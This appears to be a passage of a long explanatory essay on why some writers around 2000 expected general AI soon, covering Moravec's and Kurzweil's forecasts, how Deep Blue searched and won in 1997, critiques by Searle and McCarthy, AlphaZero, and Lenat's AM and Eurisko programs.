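# Deep Blue, Eurisko, genetic programming and Moore's law as evidence, around 2000, that general AI was near

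## Who thought general AI was near around 2000, and what they pointed to

Between about 1997 and 2002, a handful of writers on computing argued that machines with general intelligence were at most a few decades away. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the domains people can handle, including unfamiliar ones. AI programs at the time were narrow, meaning they performed well only in the domain they were designed for. For example, a chess program in 1997 could beat a grandmaster but could only play chess.

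These writers, or their readers, pointed to four things. In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that changed its own rules as it ran, though outsiders knew of its successes mainly from Lenat's own reports. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, kept a growing list of circuits and other designs that his software had evolved, and he judged many of them against existing patents. The price of computing had fallen fairly smoothly for most of the century.

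People usually called that curve Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, usually given as about every two years. Strictly, the name refers to that observation, but a looser version describes how much computing power a given sum buys. The philosopher John Searle, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1999, said he had seen different versions and chose one in which the same sum buys twice the computing power every two years. AI forecasters needed the looser version because they cared about when ordinary laboratories and households could afford a machine as powerful as a brain. They often measured that power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A high-end desktop computer of 1999 ran at about 1,000 MIPS.

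A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing the right answer, such as "look at captures first" in chess. The young programmer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a starting program that can improve its own design again and again until it reaches and passes human level.

### The forecasters and their dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most detailed timetable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to have that much computing power in the 2020s, and home computers to have it before 2030, but he expected human-level intelligence to take longer. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, he expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual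 capabilities of a human being" by 2040, and thought robots would surpass people well before 2050.

Moravec imagined robots advancing in stages. Around 2010, they would have roughly a lizard's abilities and do only chores that a programmer had spelled out. A mouse-like generation would then learn from reward and punishment, a monkey-like one would rehearse its actions in simulation, and a human-like one would abstract and generalise. In a preview of his book *Robot*, Moravec stated the assumption behind these stages, that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He wrote that it would count against this assumption if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked some specific animal or human skill, because brains must then have an ability that computers lack. He saw no evidence of such an ability.

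Moravec described how his predictions had changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he thought that a trillion operations per second would be enough, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble them in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in about 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he no longer counted on governments and was waiting for a $10,000 computer, in 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he raised the requirement to 100 trillion operations per second, which is the 100 million MIPS above, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold in 25 years, but the last two dates barely moved because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. Moravec introduced this account as a history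 of his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence", yet nearly every entry concerns computing power. He sometimes conflated the two, as do people who quote 2030 as his date for intelligence.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on reading machines and speech recognition, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. He expected computers to reach the memory capacity and speed of the human brain by around 2020, but warned that this "will not automatically result in computers matching the flexibility of human intelligence", because software matters equally. He thought one way to get the software was to scan a brain and copy its circuitry.

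Later chapters describe particular years as if they had already come. In the chapter on 2019, a $1,000 device has roughly the computing ability of a human brain, but observers agree that no computer has yet passed a valid Turing Test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In the chapter on 2029, computers routinely pass versions of the test that seem valid. This implies that he expects human-level machines by about 2029, although people in that chapter still argue over whether machine intelligence equals the human kind "in all of its diversity".

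That forecast is more careful than the summaries of it. The book's jacket promised brain-level computing by 2020 "with human attributes not far behind". Boys Who Cried AI, an online collection of failed forecasts, joins Kurzweil's sentence about the $1,000 device to a claim that computers routinely pass the Turing Test, presents the two as one quotation about 2019, and marks it as wrong. Kurzweil had made the Turing Test claim about 2029. The publisher of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, credits him with predicting human-level intelligence by 2029, which is the right year, but leaves out the dispute.

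It is harder to tell how near Yudkowsky thought general AI was. In September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on the Extropians list, an e-mail list for people who hoped to take humanity beyond its biological limits. He called the long design document about halfway complete. Two months later he claimed on the list that he could build a transhuman intelligence himself. When another member, Eugene Leitl, asked for a time schedule, Yudkowsky replied that he had heard no time schedules from people who promised to remodel the basement in two weeks, either. He described his cost estimate, which began at around a billion dollars, as "Pure Intuitive".

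In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), where the Singularity means the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. He added that this was "not the most likely date". The target was a deadline, set because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules, could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a benign superintelligence in place first. It therefore reveals little about how long he thought the work would take. Boys Who Cried AI does attribute a forecast to him from 2001, that a seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though the site's wording deserves some caution after its handling of Kurzweil.

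He was far more confident than his progress justified. When he released version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000, he told the list, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Fifteen months later, *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) gave the first milestone as getting the parts to work in isolation. The second was getting them to work together to produce one thought, choreographed in advance by the programmers.

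Koza worked on genetic programming, which breeds computer programs or designs over many generations by selection, recombination and mutation. In *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (2000), he presented it as fulfilling an old wish of Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program: "Tell the computer what to do, not how to do it." Koza used "human-competitive" to mean only that a result met at least one of eight published criteria, such as matching a patented invention, so the title is not a claim about minds. He set no date for general intelligence. His later forecast, which he tied to Moore's law, was for more human-competitive results, and more intricate ones (Koza 2010).

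The philosopher Nick Bostrom also made the case, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, close to Kurzweil's date and a little before Moravec's.

### Why many researchers doubted it

Moravec acknowledged that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. They had reason to be skeptical, since experts in the 1950s had wrongly expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. The United States had funded a large project to translate Russian scientific papers by machine, but by 1960 the early translation and reasoning programs had disappointed their sponsors. Funding recovered after Sputnik and shrank again around the end of the Vietnam War, and scores of robotics start-ups failed. Moravec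 himself compared the machines produced by half a century of work to insects.

The advocates knew this history. Yudkowsky called the promise to replace human experts "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI", and he proposed to sell his first systems as a duller product, a tool to help programmers find bugs. People disagreed about the reason for the failures. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field and Moravec's adviser in the 1970s, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that what was missing was theory. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec blamed hardware, arguing that the computers available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (1998), he added that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only conscious thought, when most of human intelligence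 is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and stored knowledge.

If slow computers held AI back, the failed forecasts of the 1950s are poor evidence about the 2020s, because computers were about to become fast enough. If the field lacked ideas, falling computer prices can't be used to predict a date for general AI, since no similar trend shows when the ideas will come. Yudkowsky, though optimistic, was closer to McCarthy on this question. He wrote that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original design, and he rejected the hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

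Searle objected to Kurzweil's book on different grounds. In his review, he granted for the sake of argument all its predictions about computing power, but argued that a computer manipulating symbols understands nothing and need not be conscious, however well it performs. He may be right, but a machine could still learn and solve problems across every human domain, so his objection has no bearing on when general AI would arrive.

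### Proof, calibration and illustration

The most ambitious way to use an example such as Deep Blue in an argument about the future is as proof that a method leads to general intelligence. The win alone is not enough for this, because the advocate also has to show that whatever worked in chess would work on problems unlike chess. Searle thought Kurzweil was using the match in roughly this way, since Kurzweil frequently cited it as evidence of superior intelligence in the computer. Yudkowsky came close to using Eurisko this way. He called it "the best existing example of a seed AI" and believed his own designs could match or exceed its intelligence and generality.

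Using an example for calibration requires much weaker assumptions. Moravec took Deep Blue's level of skill and the amount of computing behind it, and used them to check his estimate for the whole brain. Deep Blue could be useful for this check even if its design contributed nothing to a thinking machine, provided the numbers are sound.

Deep Blue could also illustrate what was still missing. Kurzweil's prologue lists chess among several "intelligent yet narrow domains" in which computers already exceeded people, but says they could not describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film or tie a pair of shoelaces. In a message of June 1999, Yudkowsky named Deep Blue and Eurisko as rare cases of "scalable software", which gets better and not merely faster with more computing power. His point was that word processors and accounting programs lacked this property, and that programmers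 would need a new language to give it to them.

Writers switched between these uses without saying so. A page after listing things computers could not do, Kurzweil returned to chess, this time for calibration. He wrote that in 1990 Kasparov was confident no computer would come close to beating him, but the machines gained about forty-five rating points a year, and one surpassed him seven years later. Kurzweil expected people to have the same experience in other fields. His argument depends on other skills responding to extra computing power as chess had. It was also easier to watch the gap close in chess, which had a rating scale, than in a skill like tying shoelaces, which had none.

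## Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov and what it was said to show

Chess let people compare machines with human players year by year. Kasparov recalled playing thirty-two chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue. How much that loss reveals about general intelligence depends on how Deep Blue found its moves, which its designers described in detail.

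### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue followed a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999), who designed the machine's chips, explains the scheme in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. With unlimited time, a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game and score each ending +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It would then work backwards, giving each position the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the computer is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is, since the opponent will choose what is worst for the computer. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

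Chess has far too many lines of play for a computer to follow them all. Shannon proposed looking only a limited number of moves ahead and then scoring the position with an evaluation function, a formula that usually expresses one side's advantage in pawns.

Suppose the computer has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program stops there and scores each resulting position in pawns, from the computer's point of view.

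| Computer's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | not computed | not computed | −0.5 or worse |
| C | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The opponent would answer A with reply 2, so A is worth +0.3. Reply 1 to B leaves the computer half a pawn down. A already guarantees more than that, so the program can drop B without scoring the other two replies. Even if both would lose the opponent's queen, the opponent can play reply 1 instead. C is worth +0.4, so the program plays it.

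Skipping the rest of B is an example of alpha-beta pruning, which saves work without changing the answer. The amount saved depends on the order of the moves. In the order above, the program scores seven of the nine positions. It would score only six if it began with C, but all nine in the order B, A, C. With near-ideal ordering, a program can search about twice as deep for the same effort. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and Hsu calculated that at this scale pruning could make the search up to 40 billion times faster.

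A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If the computer's queen has just taken a pawn, the evaluation function counts an extra pawn, although the opponent may be about to take the queen. Chess programs therefore keep searching captures past the depth limit, until one side has none left or would do better not to capture. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, this "quiescence search" helped as much as four extra plies (a ply is a move by one player). It usually makes the search two to four times larger, whereas four more plies can make it a thousand times larger.

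Deep Blue ran on 30 IBM processors, each controlling 16 of Hsu's chess chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, producing about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, producing about a million, and the 480 chips searched the last four and the captures beyond them. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole system sustained about 200 million. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. By that figure, Deep Blue did the equivalent of around 8 trillion instructions a second. Moravec used this kind of conversion to check his estimate of the brain's computing power.

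Deep Blue's software searched further along lines where one side's moves left the other with few real choices, as in a series of checks. During the match it followed such forcing lines to about 40 plies, or 20 moves by each side, while the ordinary search reached about 12 plies.

Hsu and two other members of the team, Murray Campbell and Joe Hoane, described the finished machine in a paper titled *Deep Blue* (2002). Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of their weights by hand. For example, before the king castled, the chip calculated how safe it would be on the king's side, on the queen's side and in the centre. It then combined the three numbers according to how easy castling would be and the relative safety of the three places. Hsu remarked that he could design this without playing chess well, because he only needed to know whether a feature was important,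 and others could adjust its weight later in software.

Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and the team supplemented it with statistics from 700,000 high-level games. The machine also had endgame databases that gave the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credited the victory to all of these parts working together and did not single out speed.

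### The match and the six games

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but according to Hsu, Kasparov then pinpointed the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed was not enough. The machine had gaps in its chess knowledge, and a person who found one could exploit it repeatedly, because people learn during a match and computers were bad at doing so.

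The team therefore put chess knowledge ahead of speed. Further work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the programmers worked on knowledge instead. They also made the weights of the evaluation function adjustable so that they could correct weaknesses found during the match, and they changed weights between the games in 1997. Kasparov adapted to his opponent by himself, while Deep Blue depended on its engineers to adapt it to him. This is a large difference for an argument about general intelligence, because learning from new experience is central to what the term means.

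The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were drawn. Deep Blue won the sixth and took the match 3.5 to 2.5.

The dispute arose from the second game, which the columnist Charles Krauthammer described in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). Kasparov deliberately steered into a closed position, in which the pieces have little contact and there are few captures to calculate. Computers had tended to play aimlessly in such positions. Deep Blue slowly built up pressure until he resigned, and a grandmaster commenting on the game could not identify his mistake. Kasparov then spoke of the "hand of God", hinting that someone at IBM had intervened.

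Kasparov wanted the machine's logs, but IBM refused to hand them over during the match. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this reasonable. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he pointed out that a chess master could follow the machine's calculations by reading the logs, so giving them to Kasparov would have been like letting IBM bug the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. Replaying the position would not have shown whether a person had intervened, because the processors could exchange messages in a slightly different order the second time, and the machine might then choose another move. Krauthammer, writing two weeks after the match, saw absolutely no evidence of tampering. IBM later published the logs, and nobody has used them to show that a person intervened.

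In the deciding game, Kasparov played the moves of a well-known opening in the wrong order, and Deep Blue had the punishing reply in its opening book. Kasparov resigned twelve moves later. Memory and preparation explain that result better than depth of calculation does.

Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. Hsu put Deep Blue's performance at a rating of about 2875, against Kasparov's 2815, but did not take the number very seriously. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39 percent chance of scoring at least 3.5 out of 6. A player about 70 rating points weaker would score that well roughly one time in six. Hsu had somewhat better evidence from private games, in which a smaller version of the machine scored more than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project. He judged this version to be among the ten best players in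 the world.

IBM declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue, so no further games could test which player was stronger. Matches over the next few years suggest that the best human players and the best programs were close in strength. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, drew a match with the commercial program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. Kramnik lost a match to Deep Fritz in 2006.

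The match showed that a machine could beat the world champion over several games at tournament speed, about three minutes a move. Fast chess had been much easier for computers, which first beat a grandmaster in a five-minute game in 1977 but took another eleven years to do so in a regulation game. McDermott admitted telling his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. For forecasts about general intelligence measured in decades, the kind of process by which machines overtook people at chess matters much more than whether they did so in 1997 or 2006.

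### Krauthammer and the humanlike game

Krauthammer thought the second game mattered far more than the result. Grandmasters had said that if they had not known who was playing, they would have taken the machine for one of the great human players. He concluded that Deep Blue had passed the Turing Test, but only for chess, which he called "a very big caveat".

Krauthammer then asked how this could have happened when nobody had been trying to imitate human thought. Hoane had told reporters, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way," and explained that the team played chess through sheer speed of calculation. Krauthammer took this as a sign that enough calculation can turn into something like intuition, as he believed it had when brains evolved to be larger. If that could happen by accident in chess, he saw no reason in principle why it could not happen elsewhere. Even so, he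 thought a more general intelligence might need decades more of faster computers, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries after that. Despite its alarming title, his article gives a slower timetable than Moravec's or Kurzweil's.

The argument relies on Hoane's description, which leaves out the evaluation function. After the 1996 defeat, the team spent a year adding chess knowledge the machine had lacked, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. By 1997 the chips were scoring control of squares, pawn structure, blockades and safe outposts for the pieces, which a strong player considers when there is nothing to capture. Deep Blue may well have played the second game like a person because people had put human ideas about such positions into it. If so, the game shows how well hand-written chess knowledge works when combined with deep search, but it gives no reason to think that search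 alone would produce judgement in a field where nobody had written down the knowledge.

Deep Blue's resemblance to a great human player was also incomplete. Analysts reported the next day that Kasparov could probably have drawn the game from the position where he resigned, which means that the machine had lost much of its advantage. A chess game is also a very limited form of the Turing Test. The judge sees only a list of moves, whereas Turing's version is hard because the judge can change the subject.

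### Kurzweil, Searle and page 290

Kurzweil had predicted, to within a year, when a computer would beat the world chess champion. Searle complained in The New York Review of Books that Kurzweil used this success as a credential, so that readers would see his prediction of artificial brains as the same kind of forecast. The complaint is fair, since everyday intelligence, unlike chess, had no rating scale from which Kurzweil could extend a trend.

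Searle also argued that Deep Blue had not been playing chess at all. He imagined a man who does not know the game, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a chessboard. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back, and if the book is good enough, he wins. The people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess merely by running a program, since the man does everything the computer does. This Chess Room is a variation on his older Chinese Room argument, in which the symbols are Chinese sentences. Moravec complained in a letter to the same magazine that Searle had repeated a "hoary" argument (Moravec 1999, *Letter from Hans Moravec*).

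Searle's Chess Room argument, like the rest of his review, does not challenge the forecasters' dates, because the man in the room wins his games. His comparison of Deep Blue with a pocket calculator is more damaging to the forecasters. A calculator beats any mathematician at arithmetic, and nobody infers that it will soon be good at anything else. Kurzweil needed a reason to think that chess was a better guide than arithmetic to what computers would do next.

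In a reply to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil rejected Searle's claim that he had used the match to show that computers were more intelligent than humans. He wrote that he had done the reverse, discussing the match on page 289 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* because it showed a clear contrast between the human and machine approaches to chess. Searle answered by quoting the next page, where Kurzweil responded to the charge that the machine was only crunching numbers. Kurzweil wrote there that one could say the machine "was indeed thinking through the implications" of the moves and replies, whereas Kasparov had little time for thinking.

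Searle was right that Kurzweil had described Deep Blue as thinking, and as thinking more than Kasparov. Kurzweil softened the claim slightly with "one could say", but he still made it, and his flat denial gave readers no hint that the passage existed.

But the passage does not support Searle's charge in his review, which was about superior intelligence. Kurzweil used the word "thinking" here only for working through moves and countermoves. In remarks published in Partisan Review (2000), he said again that Kasparov has no time for this during a game and can consider perhaps a few hundred possibilities. Kasparov relies instead on recognising patterns, drawing on about a hundred thousand positions he has already studied, and Kurzweil called this ability the essence of human intelligence. So he credited Deep Blue with more of the activity he considered less important. The glossary of his book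 gives Deep Blue as an example of an "idiot savant", a system with great skill in a narrow task and little ability outside it.

Kurzweil's account of his own book was the more accurate one on the main point. He believed that computers had surpassed people at chess, but his book's argument did not depend on Deep Blue being more intelligent than a person. He also thought the machine lacked something important. By his account in *Partisan Review*, he suggested to Campbell that the team fill this gap with a neural network, a program that learns from examples and is loosely modelled on brain cells, and train it on every master game of the century. Campbell liked the idea and they set up an advisory panel, but IBM cancelled the project.

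### Brute force and racing fruit flies

Yudkowsky gave Deep Blue even less credit. In a post of 1 September 1999, he acknowledged that its designers had found new ways of shaping the search, but concluded that "it was simply brute force that crushed Kasparov", meaning that it won mainly by examining very many possibilities quickly. He said the feat could not be compared to cognition and called it "an autonomic process that happened to play chess", likening it to bodily processes that run without thought, such as a heartbeat. A few months earlier he had used Deep Blue as an example of software that improves with more computing power, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it resembled a mind.

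The word "simply" is an overstatement. Deep Blue already had a fast search when it lost to Kasparov in 1996, and by Hsu's account the team won the rematch after prioritizing chess knowledge over speed. Yudkowsky could have answered that people supplied the knowledge and that the machine's own contribution was still the search.

Commentators often said in the week of the match that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly", without understanding the position. McDermott objected that any successful explanation of intelligence will describe it in terms of small steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one simply occurs to the grandmaster, and we call this insight. A computer that did the same thing would have to check the positions one by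 one, and anyone who read the program would call it blind. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, so the fact that a grandmaster does not notice a huge search is poor evidence that none takes place. McDermott himself doubted, though, that grandmasters searched as Deep Blue did.

McDermott still thought Deep Blue was not intelligent, or only "a little bit" so, because it could do so little. It could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won. This is a better reason than Yudkowsky's for doubting that the match was a step towards general intelligence, because it does not depend on any theory about which processes count as thought.

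In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and convenient to study. John McCarthy, who also thought AI lacked theory more than computing power, wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

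McCarthy meant that programmers had stopped studying abilities that harder problems require, because raw computing power won more tournaments. Human players consider only a few promising moves in each position. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better. This is feasible in chess, which has about 40 possible moves in a position, but hopeless in Go, which can have 361. An early Soviet program could recognise that a move resembled one it had already rejected, and skip it. Programmers abandoned that idea as well, and by 1997, McCarthy wrote, programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

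People also divide a chess position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse them somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play almost as well as before, because they divide up every kind of problem this way, but a program like Deep Blue would face so many moves that it could not search deeply.

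McCarthy overstated one detail, as he acknowledged in a footnote after someone told him that Deep Blue's chips did discard some moves unexamined near the end of the search. His larger argument still counts heavily against treating the victory as proof of a method. If Deep Blue won without the abilities that harder problems require, its success shows only that chess does not require them. Deep Blue used "many millions" of times more computing than a human player, which McCarthy took as a measure of how little researchers understood.

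He proposed making chess scientific again by limiting the computing power in tournaments, for instance to one second a move on a single design of machine. He was not optimistic about finding the money. In the 1970s he had explained to an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to recognising complex patterns in general. The official accepted the explanation but asked that the dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

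### The charge of shifting standards

Admirers of Deep Blue replied that people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a program has it. *Happy Deep Blue Day* (Davies, 2006) calls the match a great example of this and repeats a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". Kurzweil had predicted that people would respond to the defeat by deciding that chess was not very important anyway.

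Some people lowered their opinion of chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007) that chess had supposedly required brilliant thinking that would forever be beyond a computer. The clearest case is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not.

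The charge does not fit McCarthy, who made the same complaint in a 1989 draft, eight years before the match. He wrote that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport and a business. A program had just beaten its first grandmaster, and he already objected that it needed millions of times as much computation as its opponent. The charge does not fit the machine's builders either. Hoane denied that the project was AI, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder observed in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that IBM was taking the surprising position that a machine could beat the greatest player in history and yet be fundamentally stupid. IBM had a commercial reason for this modesty, as it wanted to sell the same type of computer for traffic control and other ordinary work.

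Hofstadter's change of mind seems reasonable. He had hypothesized that only a general intelligence could play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue disproved this by playing at that level while being unable to do anything else, and he dropped the hypothesis. Anyone who kept chess as the test would have had to call Deep Blue a general intelligence, which not even Kurzweil did. Hofstadter and McDermott both compared the machine to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter meant that playing chess well does not require deep thought, while McDermott meant that an unfamiliar method may still count as thinking. They disagreed about what to call the process, and neither view implies that the machine could do anything besides play chess.

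The charge is partly fair when made against people who dropped chess as a test but stayed just as confident about what computers could never do. Having been wrong about chess, they should have become less sure about other supposedly impossible tasks. Their error is a reason to distrust flat statements that general AI is impossible or centuries away, but it does not support any particular date or show that Deep Blue was a step toward general AI.

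### Programs that taught themselves

Not all game-playing programs depended on hand-written knowledge as Deep Blue did. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved partly by playing against itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used self-play to train a neural network called TD-Gammon, which came close to the level of the best backgammon players. This approach took much longer to succeed in chess.

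The change came with AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind. David Silver and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave the program only the rules of each game. A neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A tree search used these numbers to choose which lines to explore. The program played against itself in this way, and training on these games moved the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search had preferred and its estimates closer to the actual results. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from.

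At first AlphaZero played at random. After four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million and Deep Blue 200 million.

AlphaZero removed the largest human contribution to Deep Blue's play. Hsu's team had spent years deciding which features of a position mattered and how much, whereas AlphaZero's network learned to evaluate positions itself, using the same algorithm for three different games. It also went some way towards what McCarthy had wanted, since the network directed the search to a small number of promising moves instead of examining everything. This saved computation only during play, and McCarthy would have been less pleased with the training,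 which used far more computation than any human needs to learn to play.

McCarthy wrote in 1997 that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for playing Go well, and that nobody knew how to make computers do this effectively. Hsu also thought in 1999 that Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its programmers had not given it a procedure for dividing the board. Either AlphaGo did not need this ability or its network learned something like it in training. Both possibilities weaken McCarthy's assumption that researchers would have to understand such mechanisms and then write them into programs.

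After the 2018 world championship, Kasparov wrote that a smartphone chess app could by then be stronger than Deep Blue, but that AlphaZero showed chess was still useful as a laboratory for studying cognition. Chess is an unusually convenient laboratory, however, because a program can play millions of games at no risk and with little expense beyond electricity and hardware, and every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw from which it can learn. DeepMind's later program MuZero could plan ahead without being given the rules because it learned to predict the consequences of moves, but it still relied on a score and an enormous amount of practice. Silver and colleagues had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the one that learned chess could not play Go. Like Deep Blue, it also could not discuss the games it played.

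## How Eurisko changed its own rules

AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing, but it could not change the learning procedure its programmers had written. More than thirty years earlier, Douglas Lenat had tried to write a program, Eurisko, that could improve its own learning procedure as well. Eurisko resembles a seed AI because it stored the heuristics that guided its work in the same form as the things it worked on, so it could apply them to one another.

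### AM's path from sets to prime numbers

Lenat's *AM* (1976) described Eurisko's predecessor, a program that used heuristics to develop new mathematical concepts. AM generated examples, looked for patterns in them and defined new concepts from old ones, but it did not prove anything.

In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat writes that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. Each concept had about 20 slots, such as Definition, Examples and Generalizations, and most were empty at first. Filling one slot counted as one task, so AM began with about 2,000 tasks. It ranked them on an agenda according to the reasons for doing each one, and took the task at the top. The relevant heuristics could then fill in the slot, add more tasks or define a new concept.

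One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal sets. It picked pairs of sets at random, and hardly any were equal. AM had a heuristic for defining a looser test when a test nearly always failed. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains how AM loosened its test for equality. The original test took an element from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated this until nothing was left. AM deleted the check, so the new test removed one element from each set, whatever the elements were, and two sets passed if they ran out together. The sets {cat, dog} and {3, 7} fail the old test but pass the new one because they have the same number of elements. The new test led AM to the concept of number.

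AM went on to arithmetic, and in one run it arrived at multiplication in four different ways. Inverting multiplication gave it a function that lists a number's divisors. Another of its heuristics was to collect the inputs that produce a function's extreme results. A very short list of divisors is an extreme result, so AM collected the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It also collected the numbers with exactly three, found 4, 9, 25 and 49, and conjectured that all such numbers are perfect squares. Later it conjectured that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

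Lenat rated 125 of AM's first 200 new concepts as acceptable (62.5 percent), but only 29 of the next 300 (under 10 percent). He counted a concept as acceptable only if mathematicians had already named it and AM had found a nontrivial conjecture about it. The figures therefore measure how well AM rediscovered known mathematics, and critics later disputed how much of it AM had rediscovered by itself.

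Lenat first attributed the decline to AM having only set-theory heuristics to guide its work on numbers, so that it wasted time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. To test this, he added by hand a heuristic that discouraged conjectures linking primes with addition, and ran the second stretch again. AM still found the 29 acceptable concepts, and the number of poor ones fell from 271 to 260. With a more general heuristic instead, which favoured conjectures linking a concept to the operations used in defining it, AM found 27 acceptable concepts and 220 poor ones.

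The second heuristic raised the success rate by only one or two percentage points. Lenat concluded that AM would need a few tens of new heuristics to keep up its original rate. His estimate is plausible if each new heuristic helps as much as the second one did, but he had tested them only one at a time.

### Why the same method failed on heuristics

If AM needed new heuristics, perhaps it could find them the way it had found the primes. Lenat and John Seely Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that adding heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore had seemed straightforward. In 1976, Lenat began letting the heuristics modify each other, and the results were consistently terrible.

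In *EURISKO* (1983), the main account of the new program, Lenat traced the failure to the way AM had stored its concepts. Each definition was a short program in Lisp, John McCarthy's programming language. For example, AM's definition of a set of sets had two conditions: the object must be a set, and every element must be a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both conditions defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM made such changes without any information about what the definition was for. The changes often worked because McCarthy had built Lisp on the foundations of mathematics, so useful mathematical ideas tend to be short in Lisp and close to other useful ideas. Given this, Lenat wrote, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

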